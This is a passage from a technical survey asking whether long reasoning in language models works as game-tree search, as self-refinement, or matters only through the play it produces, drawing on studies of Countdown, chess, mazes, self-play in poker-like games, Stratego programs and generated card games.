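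Brown also has a reason to prefer a different mechanism, which is that the poker methods break down when there are too many hidden possibilities. A player in two-player hold'em can hold only 1,326 different hands, so a program can consider each one. In Stratego, each side hides the identities of 40 pieces, and Brown puts the number of possible arrangements close to 40 factorial. He told Latent Space that improving general reasoning was therefore more valuable than extending the poker methods, and that he expected a general model to play the card game Magic: The Gathering at a superhuman level one day. He also no longer believes that a system needs a separate model of the other players, because he thinks sufficiently capable models come to represent other agents' motives without one.

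Long reasoning clearly counts as search under Brown's broad definition, but so does majority voting, which expands no tree. The definition also doesn't cover exploitability, which extra computation can even increase, as unsafe subgame solving did in the large flop game. The 100,000-fold gain in poker came from a particular algorithm that handled hidden information correctly, so it can't show what a different use of computation would achieve. To support the stronger claim that long reasoning is game-theoretic search, a trace would have to function as a search algorithm.

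### Writing a tree as a line of text

A language model writes one token after another, which might seem to rule out a branching search. However, ordinary search programs also visit a tree one position at a time. In depth-first search, the program follows one branch to its end, returns to the last position with an untried move and continues from there. A record of those steps is a line of text. For the open version of the small game above, it could read:

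```
Try A. Reply L gives +1. Go back. Reply R gives +3.
The opponent picks L, so A is worth +1. Go back to the start.
Try B. Reply L gives +5. Go back. Reply R gives -1.
The opponent picks R, so B is worth -1.
+1 beats -1. Play A.
```

The text also serves as the search's memory. Each new token can depend on everything written before it, so the model can return to a branch it left many lines earlier.

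Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to search like this in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 can reach 18 with 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The first step has 24 options, because there are six possible pairs and four operations. The second step has 12 options and the third has 4, which makes 1,152 possible sequences.

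Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 simple search programs, based on depth-first and breadth-first search, and recorded their attempts at 500,000 puzzles as text. Each record lists the numbers still available, the operation being tried and a label for the resulting state. When the program abandons a branch, the text names the state it moves to next. Only 57% of the records reach the target. They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these records, including the dead ends, and trained a second model on 500,000 direct solutions that omitted the search.

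On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on the searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained only on solutions, even though its training data contained about 215,000 fewer correct answers. The states it visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first program, but the overlap score was only 0.57 out of 1, so it had not simply copied a single procedure. On average, it still did slightly worse than the programs it had learned from. It made about two arithmetic mistakes per attempt, while the programs made none.

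After the model had learned a search procedure by imitation, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers improved that procedure and raised the model's accuracy by another 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the original programs had failed to solve when the researchers generated the data. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve.

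Writing out the search takes many tokens. With five starting numbers instead of four, the number of possible sequences rises to about 46,000, and one record can reach 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Gandhi and colleagues kept their records short by using programs that skip unpromising branches, and that skipping branches made the programs solve fewer puzzles.

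Countdown also doesn't require the part of game search that handles an opponent's replies. The player only has to find one path that reaches the target, so Gandhi and colleagues' records contain explicit backtracking but no values passed up the tree.

### Minimax inside a single answer

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) studied a language model that both plays against an opponent and estimates the value of each move. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each. It can also write the position that results from a move, so it needs no separate program to keep track of the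 board. In chess it reaches an estimated Elo of 2,923 without searching.

In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and asks the model to evaluate each new position. More search made it stronger:

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
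| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Each doubling of simulations between 100 and 2,000 added about 50 rating points, less than half the gain given by Brown's rule of thumb for Go. The chess engine Stockfish, at its highest setting and with two seconds per move, had a rating of 3,474. The researchers estimated these ratings by comparison with ratings for fast games, though the slower versions of their system could not have played fast games in time.

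External search says little about reasoning traces, because the outer program controls the tree. For internal search, Schultz and colleagues removed that program and trained the model to write the entire search in a single answer. They built minimax trees from positions that a game engine had scored, flattened them into text in roughly depth-first order and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of these trees and its earlier data. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and its breadth, meaning how many moves to follow from each position. The model then carries out four steps:

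1. It writes a value for each move in the current position and selects the most promising ones.
2. It plays one of them, writes the new position and values the opponent's replies.
3. It continues to the required depth, then returns to the next move that it has not explored.
4. It passes the values from the ends of the lines back to the root and writes its choice.

In one chess position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. This is the same kind of correction as switching from B to A in the small game.

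The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and its chess rating rose as the trees grew. The largest trees in these games had a breadth of four and a depth of two, or at most 21 positions. Schultz and colleagues trained on some deeper trees but left out those with a breadth of five and a depth of three. A full tree of that size has 156 positions, too many to fit in the model's context.

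A transformer can therefore expand a game tree and back up values through it in its own output. Schultz and colleagues used the same architecture as ordinary language models, and although their model cannot converse, they see no fundamental obstacle to adding natural language. Their method depends on game engines to supply accurate values for training. It also covers only games without hidden information, so the experiments don't produce the mixed strategies or ranges that poker requires.

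### Backtracking without examples of search

Both groups trained their models on examples of search, whereas general reasoning models learn mainly from ordinary text and from rewards for correct answers. The experiments show that a trace can contain a tree search, but a model trained in the usual way might never write one.

OpenAI's researchers reply that some of the same behaviour appeared in o1 without anyone designing it. Hunter Lightman, who had spent more than two years trying to make language models better at mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that one new model outscored all the team's specialised systems. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it detect errors, go back and look for another path, which he had not expected from a system that predicts one token after another. Brown says the team had discussed at length how to build in backtracking and self-correction. Then, as a baseline,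 they let the model think for longer, and it began to do both. Outsiders cannot check these first-hand accounts because OpenAI has not released the raw traces.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied the same effect in two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning, without first showing them any searches. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it began to backtrack and check its results more often. Llama did little of either throughout training.

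The difference was present before training began. Qwen already backtracked and checked its work more often than Llama, and the researchers argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes appears in successful answers. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on worked examples before its reinforcement learning:

- After examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.
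- Examples with the same reasoning patterns but wrong answers worked just as well.
- Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples, left Llama at about 30% to 35%.

The filler result suggests that the content of a longer trace matters, not just the extra computation it gives the model. Gandhi and colleagues then replaced the Countdown examples with 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected for these behaviours and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again caught up with Qwen.

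General models therefore learn to backtrack partly from ordinary text, which contains some examples of people trying one approach and abandoning it, and partly from rewards for correct answers, which make that pattern more common when it helps. This fits Brown's remarks to Latent Space that a model must already be fairly capable before it benefits from extra thinking, and that training GPT-2 to reason would have achieved almost nothing. The evidence from Gandhi and colleagues is limited to small models and one puzzle, and they leave open which behaviours would help in game play.

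Their experiment also shows that written backtracking is an imperfect measure of search. Early in training, Qwen would write that a result was too high before trying something else. Later it often tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. Counting phrases such as "this won't work" would have missed much of that search.

Counts of backtracking can also overstate how much a model searches. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes the training of a reasoning model, sorts the steps in a trace into types. It counts a step as verification if the model checks a result, and as backtracking only if the model abandons a failed line of reasoning and turns to an alternative. This is stricter than counting every "wait" as backtracking, but a model that discards one draft and starts another also meets the definition, even if it has no tree of alternatives.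 The Stream of Search records give firmer evidence of search because they identify the earlier state to which the search returns.

A failed line is also harder to recognise in chess than in Countdown, where the model only has to check whether the last number is the target. A bad chess move may look fine until the opponent finds the right reply, so a model has to look for that reply before it has any reason to backtrack.

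## The case that long reasoning is self-refinement and not game search

A model that reasons for longer may improve its answers through self-refinement alone, without looking for the opponent's best reply. In the strongest form of this view, reasoning models are very capable but reach good answers mostly by improving one candidate, and their usual training does not reward them for systematically considering what an opponent could do instead.

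### How often later reasoning changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that eight reasoning models gave an early answer and mostly returned to it later, which is the pattern expected of self-refinement. The researchers compared successive candidate answers within each trace. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a search would normally need more steps on the hard ones.

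*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models that began with a wrong step usually ended with a wrong answer. When the first step was already enough to reach the right answer, they still wrote for about as long as they did after a wrong one. A model can even favor an answer before it starts reasoning. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answer with its answer after full reasoning and found that the second often repeated the first one's mistake.

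These results don't rule out a search before the first candidate answer, with the later text serving as a final check. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) studied the exploration itself and found it unsystematic. They gave models eight tasks with known procedures and a fixed format for each step, so a program could check the traces. One task was the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. One solution for 12, 13, 2 and 8 is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19. QwQ-32B cycled between two failed ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens.

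Lu and colleagues also worked out how this kind of wandering would scale. Suppose a model searches a tree that has two branches at every decision and is d levels deep, and m of its end points are solutions. If the model follows up the branch it needs with probability q at each decision, its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the chance is 99% at a depth of 20 but only 57% at a depth of 50, so tests on shallow problems could miss the weakness. Skipping a branch matters more in games than in these puzzles. A model needs to find only one solution to a puzzle, but a game move is sound only if no reply refutes it, and the skipped branch may contain the refutation.

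### The claim that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University are the best-known sceptics about reasoning in language models. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), they argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. A model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, which they thought ruled out principled reasoning. They suggested that models instead retrieve approximate memories of plans.

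On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, where a plan rearranges stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, it solved one of 600.

Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that self-criticism would help. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points matched. Letting it criticise and revise its own colourings made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. They also dismissed Tree of Thoughts, a method that prompts a model to propose and rate branching steps, as a way to generate varied prompts with no deeper connection to search. They recommended using a model to suggest plans and a separate, reliable program to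 check them.

Newer models have overturned the claim about planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averages 97% on four problem sets from PlanBench, the sceptics' own benchmark.

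These results show that models can produce plans, but they give less evidence of how. When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld, they often found a standard method of putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from scratch. This method gives a valid plan without comparing alternatives. The benchmark accepted any valid plan, however long, so the model had no need to search for a better one.

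### Playing well without expanding a tree

People can also play chess well with little tree search. This point was first applied to language models in 2024, when rumours about OpenAI led some people to expect that adding tree search would let models reason through hard problems.

Suppose Black is behind in material but has a rook and a bishop aimed at the pawn in front of White's king. A second black rook blocks the bishop, and White is about to close the first rook's file, so Black must move the second rook now. Most of its moves allow White's queen to give a check that gains time to close the file. Three moves prevent this, but one of them lets White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop. By adding requirements one at a time, Black has narrowed the choice to two moves without calculating any line very far, which leaves almost nothing to search.

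Chess programs narrow their search too. With alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already found. Black's requirements also come from White's possible replies, so working them out is at least a very narrow search. Still, programs prune by general rules and examine far more positions than people, who find reasons specific to the position.

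A model that doesn't search may still play well. Schultz and colleagues' model, for instance, was already strong at chess without writing out any search. Adding requirements works in chess because each position has a best move, but in the hidden version of the small game, no single action is right. Requirements could still lead to the three-to-one mixture, but they would have to apply to the whole mixture, such as the requirement that L and R leave the opponent equally well off.

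### Traces that help without making sense

The Arizona State group has since turned its criticism from planning to the traces themselves. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that a trace can read like thinking without describing how the model reached its answer. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that parts of them may make sense to a reader. They object to relying on how a trace reads, for example by treating the word "aha" in a DeepSeek-R1 trace as a moment of insight.

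Proponents of this view rely mainly on a maze experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a trace, or record, of how the A* search algorithm found it. A* repeatedly explores from the square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Because its rules are exact, a program could check every step in a model's trace. The researchers trained other models on swapped traces, which were real A* traces from different mazes. They then trained both kinds of model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

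The table shows how many mazes each model solved. The figures in brackets are the share of those solutions that had a fully valid trace.

| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 79.9% (97.7%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
| Swapped | 83.3% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Matching, after reinforcement learning | 89.6% (98.2%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
| Swapped, after reinforcement learning | 99.5% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

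A model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops, so even irrelevant traces helped greatly. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces rose. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. On the mazes with random walls, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the traces of the model trained on matching traces less valid.

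A trace can therefore improve answers without carrying out the search that it appears to record. Models may still sometimes search in text. On mazes without loops, nearly 98% of the matching model's correct paths came with a flawless A* trace, even though a single bad step invalidated a trace. In a separate test, however, that share fell from 88% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52% on the hardest ones, where A* would have worked equally well. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Llama also limits the conclusion, because meaningless filler did not help that model learn. The swapped traces were irrelevant to their mazes, but they were still well-formed searches.

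The same caution applies to traces that look like self-refinement. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats a trace's tokens as a store that carries a computation from one step to the next, whatever the tokens mean in English. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes structured search in models whose intermediate steps are not words, and suggests that a written trace may be an incomplete account of the model's underlying search.

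### Errors that build up over many steps

Longer refinement can also make an answer worse. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack, and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others invented, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

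Jin and colleagues explain this with a formula for the error e in a model's belief after step k:

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k

Here α measures how well the model's question to itself targets the remaining error, on a scale from −1 to 1. The step size γ is how far the model shifts its belief, and ε is random error in its answer to the question. If γ is 0.5 and ε is 0, a perfect question (α = 1) halves the remaining error, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it unchanged, and a completely misleading one (α = −1) increases it by half.

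They conclude that the expected squared error falls, then rises as the trace gets longer, so there is a best length. But if γ and the average α are constant and positive, the effect of random errors levels off, and any rise has to come from a separate term for variation in α.

In most of the settings examined, over 80% of the errors came from answering a sub-question wrongly. Of DeepSeek-R1's 1,109 errors in chess, 526 involved misplaced arithmetic, such as treating the positions of pieces as numbers. Combining a fixed template, worked examples and a 1,000-token limit raised accuracy on some invented rules by 20% to 40%.

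The formula assumes that a model repeatedly adjusts a single belief, so it cannot establish that models work this way. The answer to the task is also a rule and not a move, so there is no opponent's reply to consider. When models play chess, reasoning seems to help considerably. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), reasoning models won 45.4% of their games against an opponent that moved at random, while non-reasoning models won 0.7%. Part of the gap arose because the non-reasoning models failed to follow instructions about three times as often.

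### Refining an answer when the opponent can respond

Refinement has a different problem when the best answer depends on how an opponent would respond to it. In matching pennies, two players each choose Heads or Tails without seeing the other's choice. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses Heads half the time.

Suppose a matcher refines its choice against the last reply it imagined. It drafts Heads, sees that the opponent would answer with Tails, and changes to Tails. The opponent would then answer with Heads, so the matcher changes back.

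A second matcher keeps a record of every imagined reply and chooses the best response to the whole record, or to the latest reply if the record is tied. The imagined opponent responds to the matcher's past choices in the same way. At each step, the matcher's answer is a probability of Heads equal to the share of its choices so far that were Heads.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
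| Revising matcher's answer | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |
| Opponent's imagined reply | Tails | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails | Heads |
| Averaging matcher's probability of Heads | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

The revising matcher cycles forever. Wherever it stops, its answer is a definite choice, so an opponent who predicts it wins every time. The averaging matcher approaches one half. An opponent could win at most 0.2 per game on average if it stopped at step 5, and 0 if it stopped at step 6.

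Averaging the revising matcher's drafts would also give one half here, but only because the game is symmetrical. In the hidden version of the small game, the same kind of revision alternates between A and B, so the average for A is one half instead of the correct three-quarters. Responding to the whole record does approach three-quarters in the long run.

This example illustrates a possible failure and is not a finding about language models. A model could avoid the cycle in matching pennies by remembering the answer, though memory is less likely to help a model that reasons about one poker hand at a time.

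### Training with an opponent

The usual training on problems with fixed answers puts little pressure on a model to learn the averaging method, because no opponent exploits predictable behavior. This argument is weaker if developers also train models on games.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by having them play against themselves. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and receives a reward only when the game ends. Since one side may have a built-in advantage, the algorithm keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game. It then reinforces the text from a game according to

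advantage = result − average result for that role

The training included no mathematics problems, yet it improved average scores on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. It also did better than fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on recorded games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
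| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The opponent's ability to adapt seems to matter. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its benchmark gains were smaller. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent's fixed strategy.

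The reasoning traces also changed. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games. Late in training, 78% of it included expected-value calculations and 72% worked through separate cases. In one Kuhn poker trace, the model holds the Jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet. It calculates that calling would lose 2 chips and folding would lose 1, so it folds. Here the model compares outcomes, which is more than polishing a first guess, but the case is easy because the Jack loses to either of the other cards whatever the opponent's strategy. Deciding how often to bluff with the Jack is harder because it depends on how often the opponent would call.

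Having an opponent did not guarantee long reasoning either. When the researchers removed the separate averages for each role, reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model began to output only a move, such as "bet".

Self-play raised the average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, though an instruction-tuned model without this training already won 57.6%. Win rates also do not limit how exploitable a model is. A model that trains only against its current self can cycle through strategies, much as the revising matcher does, because this method does not average over its earlier strategies.

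Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, extended this training by rewarding the reasoning as well as the result. GPT-4 gives each game's text two scores. The first, φ, is higher for abstract reasoning, such as listing cases and calculating expected values, than for rules of thumb about one game. The second, ψ, is positive if the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn, and negative if it deteriorates. The training signal becomes

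modified advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On AMC 2023, a set of easier competition problems, the model scored 60%, compared with 50% before training and 45% with SPIRAL. It also beat SPIRAL on most of the other benchmarks, but not on Minerva Math.

Five expert annotators rated reasoning from 50 games on a five-point scale. The untrained model averaged 2.48 for abstraction and 2.32 for progress from one turn to the next. SPIRAL averaged 3.24 and 3.08, and STRATAGEM averaged 4.06 and 4.18. In tic-tac-toe, the untrained model reasoned as if every turn were the first, while the STRATAGEM model noted who already held the centre and discussed how to reduce threats.

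Some of this change follows from the reward. If a model loses with an advantage of −1 but its text scores 0 for φ and 1 for ψ, the modified advantage is +0.2, and training makes that losing play more likely. The higher ratings confirm that the text became more strategic in style, but they cannot show whether the model's moves came to depend on it.

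## The case that only the resulting play matters

The search view and the self-refinement view both depend on what happens inside the trace. On a third view, a guarantee depends only on how the model plays. A strategy σ₁ assigns a probability to every action at every information set, and its exploitability, b₂(σ₁) − v₂, depends only on those probabilities, not on how the player arrived at them. If a poker program, a printed table and a language model all chose every action with the same probabilities, a best response would win the same amount from each, even if only the program had searched.

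On this view, a reasoning model would be as safe from exploitation as a poker program if its play came equally close to equilibrium. Long traces might help the model get there through search, revision or recall from training, but it would matter little which of these it used.

### Strong play without search

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, even if identical pieces are treated as interchangeable. Brown's figure of 40 factorial is higher because it counts swaps of identical pieces as different arrangements.

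In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego without searching during play, and it entered the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site. The program learned by playing against itself, using a training method that makes the strategy settle near an equilibrium instead of circling around it. DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit.

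DeepNash's record is weaker evidence of low exploitability than it seems. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games its developers counted on Gravon, but *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) points out that most players had left the site by then. The remaining opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

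Straightforward self-play has since produced a stronger result in another game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer to play a real-time strategy game, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the model beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores show that it is very strong, but they don't measure how much an opponent who knew its strategy could win.

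### Planning as one more training step

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical reason to treat the process as secondary. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, they describe planning before a move as the same kind of small change to a strategy that training makes.

The argument starts with the amount of computation subgame solving requires, which grows with the amount of hidden information. In a game where the only public information is how much time has passed, a program would have to consider every decision that could arise at that moment. With no public information, it would have to solve the whole game.

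Sokota and colleagues instead begin with a training algorithm whose latest strategy is useful in itself. (CFR does not qualify, because only its average strategy approaches equilibrium.) A planning method is "update equivalent" to such an algorithm if it satisfies the following condition. Take any current strategy and any information set. The planner must choose actions there with the same probabilities that the algorithm would use after one more round of training. The planner can therefore carry out that round for the current decision only and leave the rest of the strategy alone. It does so in four steps:

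1. Sample the hidden information, such as the opponent's cards, from what is likely if everyone has followed the current strategy.
2. Try each legal action and play the game out with the current strategy.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results for each action.
4. Apply the training algorithm's update rule to the current probabilities and these averages, then act on the result.

With enough simulated games, the averages approach the true values, so the planner's choice approaches the training algorithm's. The result of the planning then depends on the update rule.

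Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both players currently choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, rock is worth 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. The simplest rule is greedy and always picks the action with the highest value. A second rule, mirror descent, makes a limited shift towards better actions:

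new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × value)

where η is the size of the step. A third, magnetic mirror descent, also pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference strategy, the magnet:

new probability ∝ [old probability × e^(η × value) × magnet probability^(ηα)]^(1/(1 + ηα))

where α is the strength of the pull. The table shows one update with η and α both set to 1 and a magnet that gives each action a probability of one-third.

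| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mirror descent | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 41% | 33% | 26% |

If both players keep using the greedy rule, they go from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. The revising matcher in matching pennies used the same rule and cycled for the same reason. Repeated mirror descent spirals away from the equilibrium, which is to play each move one-third of the time, while the magnetic rule approaches it. In most games, the magnet's pull leaves the final strategy slightly away from equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues corrected for this in four small games by weakening the pull over time.

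Their main theorem shows that in fully cooperative games, where all players share one payoff, a sufficiently small mirror-descent step at every decision never makes the joint strategy worse. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, this kind of planning matched the best earlier search methods while taking 2 seconds per move instead of 180 or more. For zero-sum games, the evidence for the magnetic rule is experimental.

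Two of those experiments used versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Sokota and colleagues estimated each strategy's exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100, by training an opponent to attack it. Adding magnetic planning to random play reduced exploitability from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe. A network trained with the same rule scored 20 in Hex and 15 in tic-tac-toe without planning. This fits the third view, since the network was harder to exploit even though it did no planning. A better attacker might have found more weaknesses in any of these strategies.

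If planning can work this way, a trace might be sound without containing the ranges that subgame re-solving requires. A model could start from a first guess, estimate how each action would do against plausible hidden cards, and shift towards the better actions, which would look like self-refinement. But the first guess would already have to be a good mixed strategy, with suitable probabilities for the hands the model doesn't hold, and the shift would have to be small. The framework does not show that language models meet either condition.

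### A Stratego program that adds search

The 2025 Stratego program, Ataraxos, applies this theory. One network proposes moves and predicts who will win, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible sets of hidden pieces, plays candidate moves forward with its own network and averages the predicted results. It then makes one magnetic mirror-descent update to the current decision and samples a move.

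Sokota and colleagues measured the contribution of this search by changing its settings:

| Search before each move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,095 |
| 200 simulated continuations, 10 plies deep | 2,169 |
| 1,000 continuations, 40 plies deep | 2,218 |
| The same, but assuming the opponent has moved at random | 2,148 |
| The same, but with no penalty for departing from the network's strategy | 1,733 |

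The full search adds 123 points, enough for an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. Without the penalty, the same amount of computation makes the program play much worse than it does with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him. The games were spread over three weeks, and he earned extra money for wins and draws, so he had time and reason to look for weaknesses. This makes the match a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's games on Gravon, though one person's failure to find a winning strategy doesn't prove that none exists.

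Much of the program's strength comes from training. In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, the network alone beat Niemeijer, a top player, by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. The version with search then beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent. The program could therefore beat him without search, but search still improved its results.

Two processes that produce equally good play today could also differ in how much they gain from more computation. Sokota and colleagues note that their search can improve play only by a limited amount, because it imitates a single training step. They expect that a more sophisticated algorithm could keep improving play with more computation.

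### Language models in newly generated games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about how language models play. It introduces a program that generates two-player zero-sum card games with hidden information and betting. Because the games are new, a model cannot have memorised their solutions, though it can still use general knowledge of poker.

One game uses an eight-card deck. Each player gets three cards and 10 chips, and puts 3 of the chips into the pot. Players bet, may pay to peek at one of their opponent's cards, draw another card and bet again. If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose to press, hold or bluff. At the end, players add up their card values, subtract 3 points for each king they hold, and the higher total wins.

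The researchers generated 12,351 games, kept 2,000 that met conditions such as reasonable balance between the two seats, and chose 50 that differed widely. They used simulated play to score each game on five features:

- the number of situations a player can face;
- how much the best action depends on later play and unseen cards, which they call temporal contingency;
- how much the best action depends on who the opponent is;
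- how much a player gains from taking its own cards into account;
- how much a small departure from the best action costs.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. For every deal, the two models also played with the seats swapped. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know which model they faced. The ratings below estimate each model's average margin in chips. The margin is the difference between the two players' results, so a player who wins 3 chips has a margin of 6.

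| Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | OpenAI | +0.72 |
| gpt-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.64 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | Google | +0.63 |
| gemini-3.1-pro | Google | +0.63 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | Anthropic | +0.45 |
| claude-fable-5.1 | Anthropic | +0.45 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | Google | +0.16 |
| gemma-4-31b | Google | +0.05 |
| deepseek-v3.1 | DeepSeek | −0.14 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Google | −0.47 |
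| qwen-3.5 | Alibaba | −0.55 |
| llama-3.3-70b | Meta | −2.56 |

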